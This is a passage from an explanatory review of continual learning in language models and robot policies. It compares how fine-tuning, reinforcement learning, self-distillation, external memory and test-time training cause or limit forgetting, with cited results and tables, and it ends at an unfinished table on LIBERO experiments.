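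In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table shows changes in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The answers used for supervised training came from a larger Llama model.

| New task | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tasks | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
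| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

They also tested conversation by having a judge compare the model's replies with GPT-4's. The original model won 41.6% of the comparisons. After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles it won none, and after GRPO it won 42%. (In robots, *Simple Recipe Works* reports heavy forgetting when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning in a sequence of tasks.)

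### Why the model changes less

Suppose a base model gives one correct answer with probability 0.6, another correct answer with probability 0.2, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training rewards any correct answer and uses the model's own samples, it can raise both in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence from the base model is then

KL(new, base) = 0.75 log(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.2) = 0.22 nats

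If a dataset contains only the second answer, supervised training pushes the model to give that answer every time. The base model gives it with probability 0.2, so the KL divergence is log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Both trained models are now always right, but this one's KL divergence from the base model is seven times as large.

*RL's Razor* proves that the proportional change has the smallest KL(new, base) of any policy that is always right. It also proves that, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score ends at the correct policy closest to the base.

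The order of the two distributions matters because KL(base, new) best predicted forgetting in the experiments, while the proof covers only KL(new, base). In the example, KL(base, new) is infinite for both trained models, since they never give the wrong answers that the base model sometimes gave. Real models rarely give an answer zero probability. If both trained models kept 1% for wrong answers, and the second also kept 1% for the first correct answer, KL(base, new) would be 0.43 nats for the first model and 2.74 for the second. In this example, both orders give a larger value for the second model.

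### How well divergence predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* also includes a small test called ParityMNIST, because training language models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. A network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. For the digit task, it could name any digit of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

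KL(base, new), measured only on the digits, predicted the forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. The total change in the weights had an R² of 0.34, or 0.58 when each weight's change was weighted by its Fisher importance. In the language models, KL divergence had an R² of 0.71. KL divergence would be a convenient measure because a developer could calculate it without any old data.

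They then calculated, for each digit, the label probabilities closest to the network's existing answers among those that were always correct. Supervised training on labels drawn from these probabilities caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's results. So supervised training can limit forgetting as well as reinforcement learning does if its answers lead to a policy close to the original.

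*RL's Razor* doesn't explain why divergence on a new task should damage old skills, and other evidence for the link is mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, scores for safety and helpfulness fell as divergence from the original model grew, though less so in larger models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(base, new) and forgetting, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but divergence poorly predicted which of two supervised methods forgot more. Chen and colleagues estimated divergence from just 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise.

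### Which part of reinforcement learning matters

Reinforcement learning also makes bad answers less likely, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do directly. To separate this effect from that of on-policy training, *RL's Razor* compares four methods on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on a fixed set of good and bad answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depended more on where the answers came from than on whether training used bad ones.

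A penalty for diverging from the original model, which many developers add to reinforcement learning, doesn't explain the results either. The main runs in *RL's Razor* had no such penalty. When Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO, learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. Models trained with it usually forgot little too, but they learned less. On the arithmetic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

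The answers also have to be recent. In one test, Chen and colleagues had the original model answer each question five times, then trained it on the correct answers. The model forgot heavily, even though in theory this method makes the proportional change from the worked example and should have kept the model close to where it began. After learning to follow instructions, Llama 3.2 1B had diverged 20 times as far as it did with GRPO. This is probably because five samples represent the model's full range of answers poorly, and repeated training pushes the model toward those particular answers. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, and it takes less compute than generating them at every step.

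Chen and colleagues base their explanation on a simulation. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target, model), while reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty minimises KL(model, target). Researchers usually expect supervised fine-tuning to preserve more old skills, because its objective penalises a model for leaving out anything the target includes. In the simulation, this held when the policy was a single bell curve. When the policy had one curve for old skills and another for the new task, minimising KL(model, target) moved the new-task curve and left the old-skills curve almost intact. Minimising KL(target, model) drew probability away from the old skills, which lost 0.12 of their overlap with the target.

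The simulated reinforcement learner also forgot when the new task was far from anything the policy already did. A further problem, raised in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), is that one objective in a two-curve simulation of this kind fits only the new data, while the other fits a mixture that includes the old behaviour. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the target rather than the direction of the divergence.

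### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and for many tasks developers have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use such examples for on-policy training. In self-distillation fine-tuning, one model serves as both student and teacher:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
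2. The teacher sees the question and a demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own way. It calculates the probability of every possible next token at each point in the student's answer.
3. A training step moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights follow a slow running average of the student's.

This amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

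log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

where c is the demonstration. An answer earns a high reward if seeing the demonstration makes the model likelier to give it.

Self-distillation only works if the model can learn from a demonstration in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen 2.5 7B on the tool-use task. The model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with the matching one. The researchers also read 50 of its explanations and found the reasoning valid in every one. With the demonstration in its prompt, the model's answers diverged from its usual ones by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after supervised fine-tuning. A model that learned three skills in turn through self-distillation kept the earlier ones, while a model trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse at each skill once training on the next began.

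The teacher can still be a poor target. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method treats the teacher's probabilities as the complete solution at every token, and proposes limiting how far the student moves toward them. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that a self-teacher can move the student further from its starting point than it needs to move to reach the same success rate. The paper's conclusion that this causes extra forgetting assumes that KL divergence predicts forgetting.

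### Forgetting on newer tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests were too easy. One earlier study used datasets two to seven years older than the model, which might have seen similar material in pretraining. Luo, Wang and colleagues built a sequence from five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model. The backward transfer figures are calculated from the two averages. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO.

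| Method | Average just after learning each task | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 |
| GRPO with a divergence penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 |

These results show that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting, but they are consistent with the claim that it causes less than supervised fine-tuning, which lost about twice as much as GRPO. The same was true of the versions with 2 and 8 billion weights.

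Luo and colleagues blame the usual divergence penalty for measuring the wrong thing. It compares the old and new policies on questions from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on earlier tasks. They prove that

loss of reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL(old, new) per token, measured on the old task's questions and the old model's answers. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a D of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. If D is 0.01, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. A small divergence on old tasks therefore limits forgetting, but a large one doesn't show that forgetting has happened.

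The bound is compatible with the finding in *RL's Razor* that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Both can hold if divergence on the new task rises together with divergence on old tasks, which is more likely when the tasks are similar. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also measures divergence on old questions, and keeps a buffer of them to do so.

Luo and colleagues also say that the usual penalty fails to reduce forgetting, but their own figures show a reduction. With the penalty, forgetting in the 4-billion-weight model fell from 13.6 to 8.2 points, and new learning hardly changed. In the 2-billion-weight model, forgetting fell from 14.5 to 8.1 points, but the model learned 7 points less per task and finished with a lower average than without the penalty.

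### Continual Policy Optimization

Luo and colleagues' remedy limits divergence on old tasks without storing old data. For small weight changes, that divergence reduces to a Fisher penalty like the one in elastic weight consolidation. Calculating the Fisher values takes extra passes through the model, so Continual Policy Optimization estimates each weight's importance from how far it moved while the model learned the old task. After every task, it adds the weights that moved most to a protected set S. Later training then minimises

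L(θ) = reinforcement learning loss + (λ/|S|) × the sum over i in S of |θ(i) − θ_old(i)|

where |S| is the number of protected weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Penalizing the absolute value of weight changes matters because a squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, which can add up across many weights. Switching to a squared penalty lowered the 4-billion-weight model's final average from 67.3 to 57.4. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave 56.2, about the same as GSPO with no protection.

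The method also preserved skills the model had before the training sequence. On 11 general image benchmarks, the model averaged 59.5 before training, 50.9 after GSPO and 64.3 after Continual Policy Optimization. The method was much less effective at preventing forgetting in the smallest model, where its backward transfer was −14.4, almost the same as GRPO's. It still had the highest final average there because it learned the new tasks better.

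### The dispute over learning rates

Some of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from training too aggressively. When Joshi and colleagues repeated Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use test, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points, or one of the test's 97 questions, but preserved 9.27 more points on the old tasks. Self-distillation preserved only 0.85 points more on the old tasks than this gentler supervised fine-tuning.

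They also reran four of the comparisons in *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
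| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. GRPO kept some advantage in the smaller model, where it always preserved old skills better.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate and found that it couldn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Batch size may explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues used batches of 16 or 32 examples instead of 128, which gives four to eight times as many updates per pass. The original rate is also uncertain. *Retaining by Doing* lists 0.000005 for its larger models, but the released training script that Joshi and colleagues followed uses 0.00005. If the paper's figure is right, a high learning rate is a weaker explanation for the original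 losses.

Self-distillation still did better on the harder US bar exam questions. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of up to 3 points on old skills, the model gained 18.5 points with self-distillation and 7.3 with supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although it could forget badly at high ones. The researchers estimate that it requires about 1.9 times as much computing, because the model must generate new answers throughout training.

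Choosing training settings that preserve old skills requires testing those skills. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that didn't need such tests, but neither the distance the weights moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished harmful settings from harmless ones. The signals they list don't include KL divergence from the original model, which *RL's Razor* recommends.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran the most controlled test of on-policy data in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* They trained Llama students with 1 billion weights to match the token probabilities of a teacher with 8 billion, and separately varied which model generated the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. Average scores on old skills changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, whichever model generated the text, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points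 at a rate five times higher. At equal learning rates, training on the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's own. On-policy text did help the students solve harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

This is strong evidence that on-policy text doesn't protect old skills by itself. But the teachers came from the same model family as the students, and the students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Copying single answers written by people or by an unrelated model, the case *RL's Razor* addresses, may move a student further from its starting point.

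Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, found that both the training settings and the source of the text mattered. Mild supervised training raised a 0.6-billion-weight model's score on school mathematics from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no forgetting. Deliberately harsh training instead lowered the score to 42% and damaged old skills. Nie then used the damaged model to teach a fresh copy of the original, with the student starting each answer and the teacher continuing it. The student scored higher than its teacher on all three tests, reaching 46.6% in mathematics, and kept 95% of its old performance, compared with the teacher's 83%. Nie tested only one small model and didn't train a student on answers written entirely by the teacher.

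The learning-rate objection is weakest against *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from each method and included supervised runs with a learning rate and batch size as low as those in Joshi and colleagues' gentler tool-use setting. Joshi and colleagues also did not repeat the paper's mathematics test, where supervised fine-tuning did worst.

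## External memory and weights that update during use

A released model can also benefit from experience while its weights stay fixed, if notes, records or skills from that experience are kept in external memory, outside the network. Other designs update a small part of the network during use and keep the rest fixed.

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, survey memory for agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can act. They describe the agent's choice of action as

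a ~ π(a | I, o, m), where m = Retrieve(M, o)

Here, I is the agent's standing instructions, o is its current observation, M is everything in memory, and m is the part of M it retrieves. The weights in π never change, but a different m can lead to a different action.

### One episode in an agent's memory

In an invented example, a company's coding agent has to fix a bug, but the tests fail because the test database isn't running.

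1. **Record.** The agent's software logs every observation and action, including the error message, the search for the cause and the command that finally started the database.
2. **Summarise.** The model reads the log and writes a short note: if the tests report a refused connection, start the database first.
3. **Store.** The software saves the note with its date and a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things have similar vectors.
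4. **Retrieve.** A week later, the same error appears in another job. The software converts it to a vector, finds the closest notes and adds them to the model's prompt.
5. **Act.** The model starts the database at once, and the tests run.
6. **Revise.** Some months later, the company moves the database to an online service and the command stops working. The agent should now correct the note or delete it.

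An agent's memory can hold facts, past cases and skills. The database's address is a fact. The log of the first repair is a past case, which may help with a similar problem but is long and full of irrelevant detail. A script that starts the database, waits until it is ready and runs the tests is a skill the agent can reuse without working out the steps again.

Luo and colleagues' survey describes a progression from raw logs to corrected logs, and then to general rules drawn from many similar episodes. Corrections can come from the model's own review or from the results of its actions, and those based on results are less exposed to the model's mistakes. Rules take up far less of the prompt than the logs they summarize, but they can be too broad. For example, after three database failures, an agent might conclude that a refused connection always means the database is down.

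### How external memory fails

Adding a note doesn't change any weights, so it can't damage a trained skill. The agent can still get worse at an old job if the software retrieves only a few notes and new ones displace a useful old one.

Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge is often hard to recognise as wrong because it still looks relevant to the request. Some systems therefore favour recent notes. For example, a system might multiply each note's similarity to the request by 0.99 for every day of the note's age. A 100-day-old note with a similarity of 0.9 would then score 0.33, and a five-day-old note with a similarity of 0.7 would score 0.67. This ranking is useful if the older note describes the old database, but harmful if the older note is still correct and the newer one concerns something else.

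Notes can also conflict. If two of them give different commands for starting the database, the newer one may be a correction, or one may be for the test server and the other for the live server. The model can't tell which unless the notes include that detail.

Keeping everything makes these problems worse. The survey cites research in which letting the memory grow without limit made agents perform worse, because wrong entries led to wrong actions, which produced more wrong entries. Agents also tend to copy past successes too closely, so a small change in circumstances can cause a mistake.

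Finally, retrieved material has to fit in the prompt, and the model has to use it there. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) gave a language model material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked it to translate phrases into English. When the model had to learn both languages in sequence, its translations were much worse than when it learned each one separately, and little better than its pretraining alone would allow. The effect resembled catastrophic forgetting, even though no weights had changed.

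### Robots that use their past attempts

Written notes are a poor record of exactly where to grip a starfruit. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, instead give a robot policy a compressed memory of its earlier attempts at a task:

(M_t, a_t) = π(o_t, instruction, a_(t−1), r_(t−1), d_(t−1) | M_(t−1))

Here a is a short series of movements, r is the reward, d marks the end of an attempt, and M is the memory, which carries over from one attempt to the next. The weights of π stay fixed during use.

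The policy has to learn beforehand how to use this memory. Shi and colleagues trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, by reinforcement learning on six simulated tasks and saved its attempts from successive stages of training. They then froze π0.5 and trained an added module to reproduce the movements in these attempts in order, from the clumsy early ones to the better later ones. To do this well, the module has to learn how behaviour changes after success and failure, as well as what good movements look like.

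They tested the result on those six tasks and on six new ones. The table shows success rates.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with no adaptation | 48.6% | 53.3% | 50.9% |
| Reinforcement learning that updates weights (GRPO) | 59.2% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| RoboTTT | 57.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| VLRLA | 66.2% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

VLRLA outperformed π0.5 by 17.6 points on the training tasks but only 7.3 on the new ones. To check whether experience caused the improvement, Shi and colleagues repeatedly gave a simpler version of the policy the history of its first attempt. Its success rate rose once and then stayed flat, but kept rising when they added each new attempt to the memory.

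They also ran tests on real robot arms. In one, the instruction was to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there were two plates and only one earned a reward. The robot could find out which one only by trying, and its success rate rose once it had feedback from the first attempt. In another, the robot had to pick up fruit. It succeeded in 19 of 45 runs on its first attempt and in 28 of 45 on its fourth, compared with 21 of 45 for π0.5. With so few runs, some of the gain over π0.5 could be luck.

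This is adaptation over a few attempts at one task, and it requires a person or another program to supply a reward after each attempt.

The company Skylark Labs claims a longer-lasting kind of memory. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a frozen robot model with a store of "competence capsules", each recording a skill and the situation that calls for it. The robot retrieves the closest-matching capsule and adjusts the stored movement to fit the objects in front of it. If the situation is slightly unfamiliar and the attempt succeeds, the system stores the result as a new capsule, without a gradient step. When the store fills up, the system merges or drops capsules.

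Singh and colleagues report that this raised the success rate from 74.0% to 87.9% on the company's own data. In a simulated sequence of tasks, backward transfer was −0.5 points, compared with −11.4 for LoRA. A system that adds records without changing the weights should forget little, so the improvement in success is the more important claim. The robot also judges its own attempts, so it could mistakenly store a bad movement as a good one. The method covers only variations on skills the robot already has, such as a known grasp with the object further away.

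### Test-time training

Test-time training changes some weights to suit the current input. Before answering, the program takes one or more gradient steps on a loss that it can calculate from the input x itself:

θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ; x)

The model answers with θ′, and the program then normally discards the change.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used this method on puzzles from ARC, a test of working out a rule from a few coloured grids. The program rotates, reflects and resizes the example grids to make more training data, trains a LoRA on that data and then attempts the puzzle. A Llama model with a billion weights solved none of eight puzzles with only the examples in its prompt. With test-time training and settings chosen by experts, it solved all eight. The perfect score means little because the researchers had picked puzzles that this method could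 solve. But the score of zero shows that a weight update can sometimes help when a small model can't solve a puzzle from the examples in its prompt alone.

Some language models have test-time training built in. They contain a small memory network that changes as the model reads. In the simplest case, the memory is a matrix W that learns to return a value v when given a key k, using half the squared error as its loss:

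W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

Suppose W is a single row that starts at (0, 0), and η is 1. Storing the value 2 under the key (1, 0) changes W to (2, 0). Storing 0 under a second key, (0.6, 0.8), changes it to (1.28, −0.96). The first key now returns 1.28 instead of 2. If the second key had been (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first, the first key would still return 2. Memory of this kind therefore suffers from the same interference as ordinary training.

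Google's Titans design pairs a small memory module, which updates its own weights when something surprising happens, with a larger model that stays frozen, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. RoboTTT applies test-time training to robots. It scored 58.2% against VLRLA's 63.4% in Shi and colleagues' comparison, but they had to write their own version of RoboTTT because the original code wasn't available. They also gave it no rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

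### Parts that update at different speeds

In an ordinary language model, attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, responds to every new token. The feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in pretraining, never change after release. Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose filling the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different speeds. Block number b changes only once every C_b steps:

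θ_b ← θ_b − the sum over the last C_b steps of η_b∇L(θ_b; x_t)

If blocks update every 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, a text of 10,000 tokens would change the fastest block 1,000 times and the slowest 10 times. The fast blocks learn new material quickly but also lose it quickly. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a slower block may still hold what a faster one has lost, and that training can pass it back to the faster block. The idea resembles the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly, but with more than two speeds. However, a slow block still adds up the gradients from all the new text, so updating less often won't prevent forgetting unless the block's learning rate is also low enough.

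Their Hope model combines this chain with a version of Titans that also learns how to produce its keys, values and learning rates while processing input. A second version, Hope-Attention, keeps ordinary attention.

The continual learning tests used existing Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, which were converted and then trained on a further 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted customer requests and encyclopedia entries into a growing set of categories. The converted models were more accurate than models trained with elastic weight consolidation, and than unconverted models that had the same extra training and relied on their prompts. In the test with Manchu and Kalamang, a model with three extra memory levels learned the two languages in sequence and translated them almost as well as the ordinary model did after learning each one separately.

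Behrouz and colleagues also trained models from scratch. With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on eight tests of language and reasoning, compared with 56.8% for Titans, 55.6% for an earlier test-time training design and 53.4% for a standard attention model. In a separate test, removing the chain of blocks lowered Hope's reasoning score from 58.1% to 57.3%, so most of Hope's advantage in reasoning probably came from other parts of the design.

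Hope was much worse at finding exact details in long texts. When asked to find the right item among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the standard model and 60.8% for Hope-Attention. A compressed memory loses details that attention can still look up. Hope did better on another long-text test. It still worked at 10 million tokens, while large general models failed at around 128,000 to 256,000. But Hope had been fine-tuned for that test and the large models hadn't, and its score can drop a lot without fine-tuning.

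All of these tests are short compared with years of use. They don't show whether Hope would still have a skill after months of learning other things.

### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger and colleagues' main proposal, SEAL, makes lasting changes to the weights. When the model receives new material C, it writes a "self-edit", SE, which can contain training text, training settings or both. The program then fine-tunes the model on it:

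θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, here with LoRA. The model first learns, through reinforcement learning, to write useful self-edits. For each practice passage, it writes five lists of facts that follow from the text. The program trains a separate copy of the model on each list and tests each copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the text. It keeps the list that produced the best answers, then fine-tunes the original model to write more lists like it.

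The table shows how accurately Qwen 2.5 7B answered 974 questions without seeing the passages. The model learned one passage at a time in the first column of results and 200 together in the second.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3% | 39.4% |
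| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's lists on single passages is too small to matter, but a 7-billion-weight model learned to write training text as useful as a much larger model's. On the eight ARC puzzles, SEAL chose its own settings for test-time training and succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before the reinforcement learning.

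Zweiger and colleagues then tested repeated updates by giving the model eight passages in sequence, with a new self-edit for each. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. Nothing in SEAL's training rewards the model for keeping old knowledge. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that rejects or scales down self-edits that would cause too much forgetting.

Training SEAL also takes a lot of computation. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and each round of reinforcement learning involved 750 such tests, which took about six hours on two high-end processors. Every practice passage needs questions with known answers, too. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write the questions itself while the passage is still in its prompt.

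### Whether memory and long context are enough

The model could easily use SEAL's passages when they were in its prompt. As with the trivia facts used to test sparse memory fine-tuning, looking up the answers would be simpler than updating the weights. The dispute is mostly about whether lookup is also simpler for skills and experience gained on the job.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called continual learning a huge bottleneck. He argued that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because the models lacked basic abilities that human workers have, rather than because their managers were stodgy. Two months later, in August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to the publication *Transformer*. Sholto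 Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

Others doubt that a separate solution is necessary. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Longer prompts are one reason to take this seriously. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could already take in about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models without continual learning could still transform the world, which could be true even if Patel is right that they can't do whole jobs.

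Patel answers the case for notes with an analogy in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). A student tries to play the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries. Patel thinks that no number of students would be enough, and that AI systems limited to passing on written notes won't do whole jobs as well as people.

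The analogy is convincing for written notes, but memory can hold more than text. VLRLA stores images, movements and rewards in a form that the policy has learned to use, and its robot got better at gripping fruit with no change to its weights. This is a small example of memory improving a physical skill, but the robot could already pick up fruit, while Patel's students start from nothing. Weight updates are also unproven on this point, since SEAL's model was losing earlier material within eight updates.

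In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel (2025) argued that if models were close to learning as people do, developers would not need to train them in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel also became more specific about timing, predicting that in 2026 companies would probably release something they called continual learning. Patel thought this would count as progress, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

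Amodei's later comments were more about safety than difficulty. In February 2026, he said that learning on the job had obvious advantages but would create new alignment problems. At present, all copies of a released model are the same agent, which he said is one of the things that make alignment easier.

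## Robots that learn one skill after another

In three studies from 2026, researchers taught pretrained robot policies one manipulation skill after another. The results seem to conflict, mainly because the training methods differed and the policies started with different abilities. In the first study, policies kept their skills if they replayed enough old data and lost most of them otherwise. In the second, a policy forgot almost nothing without any replay. In the third, policies running on real arms lost most of their old skills without replay and kept them with it.

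### The LIBERO benchmark

The first two studies used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that Bo Liu and colleagues released in 2023. A policy receives camera images and a written instruction, and controls the position and angle of a robot arm's hand and how far its gripper opens. The simulator checks whether the arm completed the task. The studies here take their tasks from four suites of ten.

| Suite | What differs between tasks | Example |
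|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the bowl starts | Move the black bowl from the stove to the plate |
| Object | Which item to pick up | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| Goal | What to do in one fixed scene | Put the wine bottle on the rack |
| LIBERO-10, or Long | Scenes, objects and goals | Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it |

### Imitation with replay

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, trained policies to imitate demonstrations of each task in turn. They compared two pretrained policies with about 3 billion weights each, Pi0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with three small policies of 15 to 26 million weights. The small policies had no pretraining in vision or movement. From the second task on, half of the training examples came from a buffer of moments from earlier tasks, each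 stored with its camera images and the correct movement.

The table gives averages over the four suites. Backward transfer is in percentage points, and LIBERO's version averages the change over all later stages instead of using only the last. The column headings give the share of each old task's data kept in the buffer.

| Policy | Success just after learning (20% replay) | Backward transfer, 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
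|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 76.8% | +1.6 | −14.5 | −57.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91.9% | −2.7 | −26.9 | −75.2 |
| Small diffusion policy | 69.6% | −12.7 | −53.7 | −72.0 |
| Small transformer | 58.5% | −24.5 | −44.3 | −61.7 |
| Small vision transformer | 50.8% | −19.3 | −44.6 | −53.5 |

With 20% replay, the pretrained policies barely forgot. The paper also says that forgetting is often zero with as little as 2%, but its own figures don't support this. Only Pi0 on the Object suite came close, with a loss of 4.3 points. On LIBERO-10, GR00T lost 52.5 points, not much less than the small diffusion policy's 59.1. At 0.2%, all the policies forgot heavily. (GR00T's loss looks the worst partly because it had learned the tasks best and so had more points to lose.)

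Without replay, Pi0 lost 69.6 points on the Object suite and 56.2 on LIBERO-10. Elastic weight consolidation reduced these losses only to 60.8 and 54.3. It did not reduce GR00T's loss on the Object suite, which was 75.2 points without it and 76.6 with it, and it lowered GR00T's success at learning the tasks from 96.4% to 82.6%. *SAMBAR* (2026), which proposes another way to protect important weights in robot policies, describes the strength of such penalties as hard to tune in practice.

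GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen throughout these tests, and only the part that produces movements changed. Freezing most of a pretrained model therefore doesn't protect skills that depend on the part that keeps learning.

Pretraining helped less with forgetting than the paper's title suggests, at least when the buffer was large. With 20% replay, a version of Pi0 that started from random weights didn't forget either. But it learned much less, with 65.5% success on three of the suites compared with 86.3% for the pretrained version. Tests on versions of different sizes without pretraining suggest that larger networks forget less. Pretraining reduced forgetting more when the buffer was small.

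### Skills that come back quickly

A robot that fails at an old task may still have much of the skill. Liu, Kim and colleagues tested this with a version of the savings measure. They trained Pi0 on one task and then another, with so little replay that it forgot the first. Then they retrained it on the first task, starting from the vision and language weights it had after learning the second. Pi0 regained its best earlier score in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps. The small transformer needed between 33% and 187%, depending on the suite.

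They also swapped parts between the versions of Pi0 saved before and after the second task. The newer vision and language weights damaged the old skill more than the newer movement weights did. This suggests that the movement part still worked reasonably well but received altered information about the scene.

Pi0 may have recovered quickly partly because it had practiced one more similar task, which would also make a new skill easier to learn. The retraining also used all the original demonstrations, so a developer who has deleted them couldn't restore the skill this way. Until someone notices the failure and retrains the robot, the skill is lost for practical purposes.

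### Reinforcement learning without replay

*Simple Recipe Works* reports almost no forgetting from plain sequential training on LIBERO. Its main tests used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion weights. The researchers first fine-tuned it on a few demonstrations, which brought its success rate to between 56% and 83%, depending on the suite. It then learned five tasks from a suite, one after another, using LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning with GRPO. The only reward was for completing the task.

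The table gives the final average on the five tasks, with backward transfer in brackets. The last column gives success on the five tasks per suite that the model never trained on, averaged over the three suites.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Long | Untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
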